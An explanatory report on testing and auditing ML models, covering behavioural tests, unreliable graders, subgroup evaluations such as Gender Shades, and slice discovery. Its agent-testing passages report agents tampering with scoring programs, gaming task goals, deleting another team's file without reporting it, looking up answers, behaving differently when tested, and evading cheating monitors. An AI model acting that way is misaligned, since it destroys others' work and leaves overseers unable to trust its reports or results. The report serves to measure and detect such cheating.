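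Among the top 12 models, when a model failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it failed on only one of them in 61% to 85% of cases. A tester who had written only one question for each behaviour would therefore have missed most of these faults. Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which produced 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three questions produced 11 failures between them. The researchers had checked that the four questions used the same logic and had clear answers.

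Letting a model reason for longer helps with some tasks much more than others. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all sixteen tries rose from 55.1% at low reasoning effort to 97.5% at high effort. On questions about images, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

People make mistakes on these questions too. Individual volunteers were right 90.8% of the time when they answered the original question in each family once, without tools. They did not repeat questions or answer the variants, so nobody knows what a person would score on all sixteen.

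### A test suite for agents

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios and 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

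GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so always cheating in one scenario adds 4 percentage points to an agent's rate. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, is too small to mean much, but no single scenario could explain the difference between 1% and 63%. As with any constructed test, the rates apply only to the scenarios tested.

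### Edits that change the right answer

About 38% of the violations that Cho and colleagues examined were false alarms. The most common cause was a faulty edit to the test question. For example, a tool meant to introduce a spelling mistake changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", which a person might not understand either. Other false alarms arose because the software that compared the answers sometimes treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different, or "son" and "successor" as contradictory descriptions of how Charles II was related to Charles I.

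Rerunning the test does not filter out false alarms caused by faulty edits. Of these false alarms, 46% recurred on all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. A real fault may depend partly on chance, but a question made unreadable by an edit is unreadable on every run.

The problem also occurs in tests that people write carefully. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families of questions that at least three out of four volunteers could answer. They audited the wording, variants, recorded answers and grading, and discarded 115 of the families (46%).

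Teams can check a sample of tests before they trust the failure rate. Cho and colleagues found that some relations produced many violations and few false alarms, and suggest starting with those. They also suggest looking first at the failures in which the two outputs differ most. Comparing outputs causes fewer false alarms when a task has a fixed set of answers. When the model had to choose one of three labels for a pair of sentences, none of the false alarms came from this comparison. The hypothetical airline's message-sorting model has a fixed set of queues, so most of its false alarms would come from the edits.

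### Inputs that customers would not write

CheckList includes the test sentence "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". The three commercial services failed on 98% to 100% of sentences like this. Few passengers write that way, so the result arguably matters little to an airline.

Ribeiro and colleagues answer that CheckList also edits real messages, which keep the language that customers use. When the researchers added random web links or usernames to real tweets, Amazon's service changed its prediction for 24.8% of them. Links and usernames are common in tweets, so a company that analyses social media should take that failure more seriously than the one about Tuesday. An odd test sentence can still be useful, because staff can search stored messages for the same construction.

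*Humanity's First Exam* is open to a similar objection. The researchers chose questions partly for their "shock value", or how absurd a failure would look, and most of the images came from an image generator. Volunteers did better on the visual questions than on any other type, which suggests that the images were clear enough to be fair. But an airline with a text-only chatbot can't learn anything about its own failures from the benchmark's 73% share of visual errors.

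### Failures that nobody thought to test for

In the CheckList study, participants working unaided wrote no tests of negation or the order of events, although BERT handled both badly. A list of capabilities prompted other participants to test both. But no list is complete, and Microsoft's team thought of tests that the researchers had not, including tests of hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and of complaints that imply an unmet expectation, such as "There was no AC".

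Passing a test can also create false confidence about a broad subject such as fairness. All three commercial services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that this shows only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests", not that they are fair.

Using several test writers with different experience helps, as does starting from failures that have already happened. Kelly and colleagues used widely shared social-media posts about models' elementary mistakes to develop a pilot set of 500 questions and then 23 categories. Language models can suggest further tests, but they work from a description of what the system should do, so their tests are likely to miss any requirement the description omits. To find the remaining faults, a team needs data it did not write, such as recorded messages.

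### Models that have seen the tests

Developers can train a model on a test by accident if the test is on the public web. Cho and colleagues took their inputs from popular public datasets and noticed that the models sometimes answered correctly even when an edit had badly garbled the text. They suspect that the models had seen the originals in training. If so, the models fail more often on new inputs than the tests measured.

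Microsoft's team had tested its service for negation and gone through many rounds of fixes, but the service still failed every test with a negation at the end. The team may have overfitted the service to its own test suite, repairing the known cases but not the underlying fault, or its tests may never have included that construction.

To guard against these problems, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their questions and held back 432, while Gray Swan keeps its test items private. But outsiders cannot check hidden tests for mistakes, and the audit of *Humanity's First Exam* showed how common mistakes are. Publishing a representative sample, as Kelly and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise.

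A team can measure overfitting to its own test suite by writing new tests to the same specification. Suppose the airline's model passes 98% of 400 familiar tests and 85% of 200 new ones. The 13-point difference is well outside the margin of error of about 5 points, so the familiar tests clearly overstate the model's performance. This comparison works only if the new tests are no harder than the old ones, which the airline can check by running both sets on a model that nobody tuned to either.

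Agents may also be able to look up the answers during a test. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this "solution contamination" and defines it as using information that would not be available in the real setting the test imitates. Keeping a task out of the training data does not prevent this, so testers also have to control the agent's access to information and review the records of its actions. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is one reason to test on recorded traffic.

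### Unreliable graders

Suppose a grader catches a share d of a model's real failures and wrongly fails a share f of its good replies. If the true failure rate is p, the reported rate is:

reported failure rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

The airline's chatbot gives a bad reply 2% of the time. Its grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly fails 3% of good ones. The reported failure rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4.7%, and only 38% of the replies that the grader fails are bad. If the airline halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 3.9%.

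The airline can correct for this if it knows d and f:

p = (reported failure rate − f) / (d − f)

To estimate them, people have to mark a sample of the replies the grader passed and a sample of those it failed. The correction becomes unstable when the true failure rate is small compared with f, because a slight error in f then changes the answer a lot.

Testers can also apply behavioural tests to the grader. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes a system that writes such tests automatically. Claude Opus 5 reads a grader's instructions, its code and some sample inputs, then lists what the grader should be able to do. For each ability, it writes recipes that each pair an edit with its expected effect on the score. One recipe for a toxicity grader adds belittling remarks without swear words to a neutral text, after which the toxicity score should not fall. In the paper's example, the added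 passage compares a neighbourhood association to a daycare room.

A panel of three GPT-5.2 judgements then decides whether the recipe suits the grader, whether the edited text makes the intended change, and whether the expected effect applies. Only 57% of the cases passed all three checks:

0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57

The weakest step was making the intended change, the same step that caused most of Cho and colleagues' false alarms.

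Ludwick and Hsiao found faults in graders for all five qualities they tested: faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. The system produced 108 suitable recipes, whereas an earlier tool with a fixed library had seven and found no faults in the professionalism or toxicity graders. Of the 77 recipes that yielded mostly valid cases, 31 (40%) exposed at least one fault. This percentage is not the graders' error rate, because one failed case was enough for a recipe to count and each grader scored each text only once. People did not check the tests, so some of the faults may be errors by the GPT-5.2 panel.

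There is better evidence that the SANE tests measure how well a model grades faithfulness. The researchers ranked 11 models by how many of the tests they passed and by how well their faithfulness grades agreed with human labels. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the older tool it was 0.10, although that tool supplied only 55 valid cases, compared with SANE's 165. The researchers had no comparable evidence for the other four qualities. When they compared the fluency grader with experts' ratings, the correlation was only 0.33, so a team that used it to choose between two chatbots could easily choose the worse one.

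Graders that look for cheating may also miss it because an agent's misconduct can be hard to spot. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested its automated monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. The monitor may still miss some cases, so the institute treats its counts as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every case it reported, which removes false alarms but does not recover missed cases.

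Some tests avoid the need for judgement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a benchmark of programming tasks by planting opportunities to cheat that software can detect when an agent uses them. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted opportunities. An agent might still find another way to cheat, so people need to read some of the runs in which the software finds nothing.

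## Measuring results for known subgroups

Behavioural tests show whether a model handles a particular kind of input. A team needs labelled cases from two groups of people to find out whether the model works equally well for both. A disaggregated evaluation reports results separately for each subgroup that the team named in advance, such as women over 80 or customers who write in Spanish.

### Gender Shades

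Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) made the method widely known with *Gender Shades*, a study of three commercial face-analysis services that labelled the person in a photograph as male or female. The two public test sets they examined consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

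| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines the error rate as one minus the precision, but its figures are consistent only if they give the share of each group's faces that the service mislabelled.)

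Splitting the results by skin type alone would have hidden much of the problem. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of darker faces overall, but 34.5% of the women's and 0.7% of the men's. About 270 of the politicians were darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for this group has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

Photo quality could have explained the errors, because the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members had portraits of similar quality. In this group, Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The researchers caution that skin colour itself may not be the cause. Darker-skinned women may also have had face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in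 the training data, and an outside test cannot separate these explanations.

### Later audits of face software

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse, mislabelling 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively. This difference suggests that publicity prompted the improvements, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so their error rates may have been falling too. The second audit also reused the first audit's portraits, which makes it a weaker test of how the updated services handled new faces.

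Tests have since found large gaps in software that searches for a suspect's face among police photographs. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the algorithm that British police use to search a national database. One of its measures was the false-positive identification rate, the share of searches that return a match even though the person is not in the database. At a lower-accuracy setting, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The figure for Black people again combined two very different rates, 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

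Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the software was several releases old. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces had pressed to keep using it after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The government said that a replacement algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. That result is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a gap that matters. In November 2026 police inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful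 Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

### Choosing groups and finding data

A team should start with the people errors could harm. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. A system can give some groups less of something valuable, such as follow-up care after a hospital stay, or it can work worse for them, as when speech recognition mishears their accent. Technical groups are worth including too, because a model may fail on images from one make of scanner.

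The team should name its groups before it sees any results. If it looks through hundreds of possible groups and tests only the one that stands out, it will often mistake a chance difference for a real one. Searching for groups that nobody named in advance requires other safeguards, which the next section covers.

Group labels also need to be chosen and assigned carefully. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because skin colour varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries. A company that doesn't know which groups its users belong to may infer them, and errors in these inferences usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose the hypothetical airline identifies Spanish messages with a language detector, and a fifth of the messages it tags as Spanish are really in English. If the model's true accuracy is 70% in Spanish and 96% in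 English, its measured accuracy in Spanish would be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 96, or about 75%.

If the airline labels 400 additional Spanish messages to measure accuracy in Spanish more precisely, Spanish will be over-represented in the test set. To calculate overall accuracy, the airline then has to weight the accuracy for each language by that language's share of real traffic.

Suitable data for a subgroup may not exist. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes an audit of widely used face datasets, in which a model sorted the faces into ten skin tones. None of the datasets, including those built to check for bias, had a significant share of faces in the five darkest tones. The model may have misjudged some faces, but a team that relies on these datasets could still have very few dark-skinned faces to test on.

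### Choosing a metric

Most evaluations of yes-or-no predictions also count missed cases and false alarms separately. Some measures change with the base rate, which is the share of a group for whom the true answer is yes.

| Metric | Meaning | Does it change with the base rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases the model gets right | Yes, unless sensitivity equals specificity |
| Sensitivity | Share of positive cases that the model flags | No |
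| Specificity | Share of negative cases that it does not flag | No |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are positive | Yes |
| AUC | Chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one | No |

The last column assumes that the groups differ only in how common positive cases are. Suppose a medical model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% in two groups, and that 10% of one group and 40% of the other have the disease. Its precision is:

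Group with 10%: 0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

Group with 40%: 0.40 × 0.90 / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 86%

The 36-point gap comes entirely from the base rates. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a free software toolbox for comparing subgroups, offer measures that reduce this problem. One of them uses "precision gain", which adjusts precision for the base rate:

precision gain = (precision − base rate) / [(1 − base rate) × precision]

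In the example it is 0.89 for both groups. Precision itself still matters, because it tells a doctor how often a warning is right.

Other metrics change with the size of the group. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk turn out to be positive. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts cases by predicted risk and averages the differences between predicted and observed rates. Chance makes these rates differ more in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 people a 30% risk, the observed rate will differ from 30% by about 1 point on average. With only 10 people, it will differ by about 11 points. The model would look much worse for a small minority even if it was equally well calibrated for everyone. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox includes a version of the measure that corrects for this.

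### Intervals and comparisons

Each group's result needs a confidence interval, calculated from the number of independent cases. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the errors of speech-recognition systems from five companies on 4,282 audio clips, which came from only 105 speakers. When they treated every clip as independent, they found what seemed to be strong evidence that race and gender combined to produce errors beyond the sum of their separate effects. That evidence disappeared when they first averaged the errors across each speaker's clips, although the separate effects of race and gender remained.

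The team must also decide what to compare each group with. Comparing every pair among 32 groups would take 496 tests. Sutariya and Petersen use one test per group, comparing it with people who differ from it in every attribute that defines it. Their toolbox would therefore compare women under 25 with people aged 25 or over who are not women. This leaves out young men and older women, so it cannot show whether a gap comes from sex, age or the combination.

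A significance test produces a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups really had equal results. To estimate it, the toolbox repeatedly shuffles the group labels and checks how often chance alone produces such a difference. Testers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a gap, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test. With 20 independent tests and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

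1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The tester then compares the second smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than the number of tests, and so on. At the first p-value above its limit, the tester stops and treats that difference and all the remaining ones as unproven.

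Suppose the airline compares each of five languages with the rest of its messages:

| Language | p-value | Limit | Evidence of a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.004 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| Portuguese | 0.012 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| German | 0.020 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | No, so stop here |
| French | 0.030 | | No |
| Italian | 0.200 | | No |

Without the correction, the airline would have reported gaps for German and French too. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect, so the airline should not conclude that its model works equally well in German. It would do better to publish the interval for each language and collect more messages in German and French.

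### Groups of fewer than 25

Combining attributes quickly produces tiny groups. Herlihy and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. It contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the set by sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gave 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 cases. Testers often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which can hide the people for whom the model works worst.

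Herlihy and colleagues' method, structured regression, uses results from related groups to improve the estimate for a small one. For elderly Hispanic women, it draws on the results for other women, other elderly people and other Hispanic people. It estimates each group's result as a baseline plus a series of adjustments:

estimate for a group = θ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Here θ₀ is the baseline. Each φ describes the group, for example with a 1 if its members are women and a 0 if they are not, and each θ is the size of the matching adjustment. Every one of the 32 groups also has an adjustment of its own, in case it differs from what its age, sex and race would suggest. Other features can describe the group's medical history, such as its average number of hospital visits. The method chooses the adjustments that make this total as small as possible:

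sum over groups of (estimate − observed result)² / variance + λ × (sum of the sizes of the adjustments)

The first part rewards estimates that match the observed results, and gives large groups more weight because their results have lower variance. The second part penalises adjustments, so a small group keeps its own adjustment only if its data strongly support it. Every estimate equals the group's observed result when λ is zero, and all groups get the same estimate when λ is very large. The researchers chose the value of λ whose estimates best predicted held-out data.

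A related method, empirical Bayes, has a simpler formula that shows the effect of group size:

estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)] × (observed − average)

Here τ² is the variance of true results between groups, σ² is the variance between individual cases and n is the size of the group. Suppose average accuracy is 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between groups, so τ² is 0.0025 and σ² is about 0.09. If a model is right for four of six people in a group, its observed accuracy is 67% but the estimate is 87%. If it is right for 400 of 600, the estimate is 68%.

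Herlihy and colleagues tested their structured regression method by treating 73,988 admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drawing samples of 5,000. The method was much more accurate than using each group's observed result, especially for small groups, and it narrowed the confidence intervals by up to 20% while keeping them reliable. Empirical Bayes and another classical method gave similarly accurate estimates.

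These methods are more accurate on average because they pull unusual results towards the rest, but this can also hide a real problem. In the speech data, structured regression lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, the group with the most errors. A team should therefore report the raw counts beside the estimates and collect more cases where the raw result looks bad. Narrower intervals may still be too wide to be useful. In the diabetes data, the researchers could not detect differences in how often the model missed patients who returned to hospital, which they attribute to small samples rather than equal performance.

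The same idea can help a company that is adding a language. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested open-weight models on matching mathematics problems in 15 languages. They could predict a model's accuracy in an unseen language to within about 6 percentage points from features such as the model's size and the amount of text available in each language. Adding results from ten problem templates in that language reduced the error to about 4 points. These predictions could help a team decide which languages to test first, but an error of 4 points is too large to confirm that a model works equally well in two languages.

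### When a gap does not mean a faulty model

Even the best possible model can score differently for two groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that this usually happens when the groups contain different mixtures of cases, no matter how much data the developers have.

Imagine a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. It can identify only two kinds of patient, those with a 10% risk and those with a 40% risk, and both figures are exactly right. Because neither risk exceeds 50%, the model predicts "no" for everyone. It is right for 90% of the low-risk patients and 60% of the high-risk ones. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B are low-risk, its accuracy is:

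Group A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 84%

Group B: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 72%

No model with the same information could be more accurate for either group. The outcomes in group B are harder to predict because more of its members have a risk close to 50%.

A hospital would probably want to help the high-risk patients, so suppose it flags everyone with a 40% risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
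| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 86% |
| False-positive rate (negative cases flagged) | 14% | 50% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |

The model's lower sensitivity for group A suggests that it neglects that group, while its higher false-positive rate for group B suggests that it gives that group more unnecessary warnings. Precision is the same for both. The hospital could equalise sensitivity and the false-positive rate only by treating people with the same risk differently or by finding better information about them. Which measure matters most depends on what a flag leads to. Missed patients are the main concern if it leads to a helpful phone call, but false alarms matter more if it leads to an unpleasant test.

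Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a controlled evaluation, which compares similar cases. The tester reweights the results for the whole population to match the mixture of cases in one group. In the first example, reweighting everyone's results to 80% low-risk and 20% high-risk gives 84%, the same as group A's actual accuracy, so the mixture of cases explains the whole gap. If half of group B's "40% risk" patients had returned to hospital, a difference would have remained, showing that the model underestimates their risk.

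The right thing to control for depends on why the groups differ:

- **The same inputs imply the same risk in every group, but some inputs are more common in one group.** Comparing people with the same inputs explains the gap.
- **A disease looks the same in every group but is more common in one.** Comparing people with the same true outcome explains the gap, provided the model does not use group membership.
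- **The same inputs imply different risks in different groups.** Neither comparison is generally enough. If the model predicts as well as possible for each group, comparing people with the same predicted risk explains the gap.

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data. When models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups. These differences explained less when models predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race or ethnicity as an input to those models improved the predictions for nearly every group.

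A controlled evaluation can also make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose a skin-cancer model performs badly on a type of lesion that is common in one group because its developers collected few examples of it. Comparing people with the same type of lesion would make the gap between groups disappear, although better training data could have prevented it. Testers should therefore report both the ordinary and the controlled results. Even when the mixture of cases explains a gap, the group with the lower score still receives more wrong predictions. Herlihy and colleagues make a similar point about speech recognition, where tracing errors to noisy recordings helps developers choose a remedy but does not reduce the harm.

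### When equal scores hide harm

The labels in a test set may reflect unequal treatment. Suppose 20 out of every 100 people in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors diagnose all 20 in group A but only 10 in group B, whose members find it harder to get appointments. A model that perfectly predicts recorded diagnoses scores 100% in both groups, yet it misses half of the sick people in group B. No analysis of those records alone would reveal the problem. Herlihy and colleagues cite a study that found a similar fault in health-care algorithms using past spending on care to predict people's need for it.

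Missing cases can have the same effect. Suppose the airline labels only messages from customers who stay in the chat, and 27 of the 30 customers whose Spanish messages the model misroutes give up and telephone. The airline would then count 70 correctly routed messages out of 73, or 96%, the same as in English.

Pfohl and colleagues show that the reason cases are missing determines how much a team can conclude. If the chance that a case is recorded depends only on the model's inputs or on group membership, the best model for the recorded data is also the best for everyone. This no longer holds if the chance also depends on the outcome, as when a clinic records mostly patients who became ill. The team then needs outside knowledge of how the clinic selected its patients. For the airline, a random sample of all incoming messages, including abandoned ones, would solve the problem. A hospital might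 have to examine a random sample of people whom doctors had not tested.

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Sutariya and Petersen illustrate their toolbox with two medical models. The first classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancerous or harmless. They removed duplicate images from a public dataset, then trained the model on 80% of it and tested it on the rest, with no lesion appearing in both parts. Accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently mainly because cancer was more common in some groups than in others. There were no significant differences between groups in AUC. The model's predicted risks were also badly wrong overall, but AUC does not measure this because it depends only on how a model ranks cases.

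The second model looks for diseases in chest X-rays and can also report "no finding". To build a test set of 1,757 images, the researchers randomly drew 35 examples of each label from each of five racial groups, or took every example where there were fewer. An earlier study had found that such models were more likely to report "no finding" for ill patients from some groups than from others. Sutariya and Petersen also found a significant gap of this kind, but again no significant difference in AUC.

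The two results are compatible because the model ranked patients about equally well in each group but gave higher scores in some groups than in others. A single cut-off therefore produced different rates of missed illness. Given this, developers could try correcting the scores before looking for a new model. But a hospital that used the model unchanged would still miss more illness in some groups, and an evaluation that reported only AUC would not have shown this. The test set had only about 350 images per racial group, so moderate differences in AUC could also have gone undetected.

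### Agents in eleven languages

It can be hard to give two groups the same test, as a comparison of AI agents shows. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which agents work in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. A language model translated the tasks, the contents of the apps and the expected answers from English into ten languages. Seven agents had three tries at each task, and the table shows how often at least one try succeeded.

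| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Every agent did worse in other languages than in English, and the largest drops tended to be in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Each task existed in every language, so the researchers could compare results task by task.

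Counting a task as solved if any of three tries succeeds understates the gap between English and other languages for some agents. Claude's gap was 9.1 points on that measure, 14.0 points on a single try and 17.5 points when all three tries had to succeed. Claude could often complete a task in another language, but less reliably than in English.

Some of the gap came from the test itself. One task asked about calendar events with certain titles, but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used words that meant job titles. To measure such problems, Caciolai and colleagues had an AI system examine a sample of Claude's failures on tasks it had solved in English. They attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to bad translations and 10% to the grader. Five people reviewed 140 of the system's verdicts and agreed with 91%. The researchers did not repeat this breakdown for the other agents.

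The share of failures caused by translation depended heavily on which failures were sampled. On tasks that Claude never solved in the other language, translation caused 59% of the failures, because a faulty task makes every attempt fail. On tasks that it sometimes solved, translation caused only 12%. A team that examined only the most consistent failures would have attributed most of the gap to translation.

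Whether larger models reduce the gap depends on how one measures it. Among four sizes of an earlier Qwen model, the difference in success rate between English and the other languages grew from 8.1 points for the smallest to 12.7 for the largest. But the rate in the other languages also rose from about 55% of the English rate to about 60%. The difference in points is more useful to a company that cares about the number of failed tasks, and reporting both rates lets readers calculate either figure.

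### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act covers subgroup results for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also report accuracy for the specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used, both in the technical documentation and, where appropriate, in the instructions. The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups' results. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

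The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that use AI. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends that manufacturers report how well a device works for relevant subgroups, including those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance does not create legal duties by itself, but a manufacturer that ignores it may have to justify its approach when it applies for approval.

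## Searching for subgroups nobody named

A disaggregated evaluation covers only the groups a team thought to name. A model can also fail on a slice that nobody has named and that has no label in the data. Slice discovery uses algorithms to search for such slices.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a model that detects collapsed lungs and split its results by whether the patient had a drain.

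| | All collapsed lungs | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Precision | | 0.90 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. Treated cases are usually harmless, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The model had probably learned to use the drain as a clue. The difference in AUC is better evidence than the difference in precision that the model was worse at recognising untreated cases, because precision depends on the base rate.

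The researchers call this problem hidden stratification. One label, such as "collapsed lung", covers several kinds of case, and the model handles some of them much worse than others. The dataset did not record drains, so splitting the results by whether the patient had one would have taken further work. A radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

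Specialists can instead list the subtypes in advance and label them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detects hip fractures and had an AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in one uncommon location. This method takes a lot of specialists' time, and it doesn't measure performance on subtypes they leave off the list.

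The researchers also tried a simple algorithm that clusters X-rays by the model's internal representation of them. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few. Someone comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. On a set of bone X-rays, however, the algorithm did not separate the subtypes that a radiologist had already identified. Such methods are still needed because clinically important failures do not always match the information that hospitals record, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out.

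### Searching a table

The search is easiest when the data form a table, with a row for each case and columns for its properties. A slice is then a combination of conditions, such as "language = Spanish and device = phone". Even a table with only ten columns of five values each has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible slices, because a slice can specify one of the five values in each column or leave the column unrestricted.

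Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, which arranges the slices in a lattice. The whole dataset is at the top, slices with one condition are on the next level, slices with two conditions are below those, and so on. Slice Finder works downwards, because slices with few conditions are larger and easier to understand. It compares the model's average loss on each slice with its average loss on all the other rows, and measures the difference as an effect size:

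effect size = √2 × (loss in slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in slice + variance elsewhere)

An effect size of 1 means the averages differ by one standard deviation. Slice Finder also applies Welch's t-test, a significance test that allows the two groups to have different sizes and variances. It uses both because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large slice, and a large difference can arise by chance in a small one.

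In one example, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, which gave men an effect size of 0.28. People in professional occupations had a higher loss, 0.45, but a smaller effect size, 0.18, because the contrast with everyone else was smaller. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

Testing thousands of slices produces many false alarms, so Slice Finder corrects for multiple comparisons by limiting the proportion of false alarms among the slices it reports. This is less strict than limiting the chance of even one false alarm. Slice Finder also leaves out any slice if a simpler version of it meets the criteria. If it reports "Spanish", it will not report "Spanish and phone", even if the model does much worse on the narrower slice.

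Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, argue that this rule can hide the slices with the largest errors. Their method, also called SliceLine, gives every slice a score:

score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all cases / cases in slice − 1)

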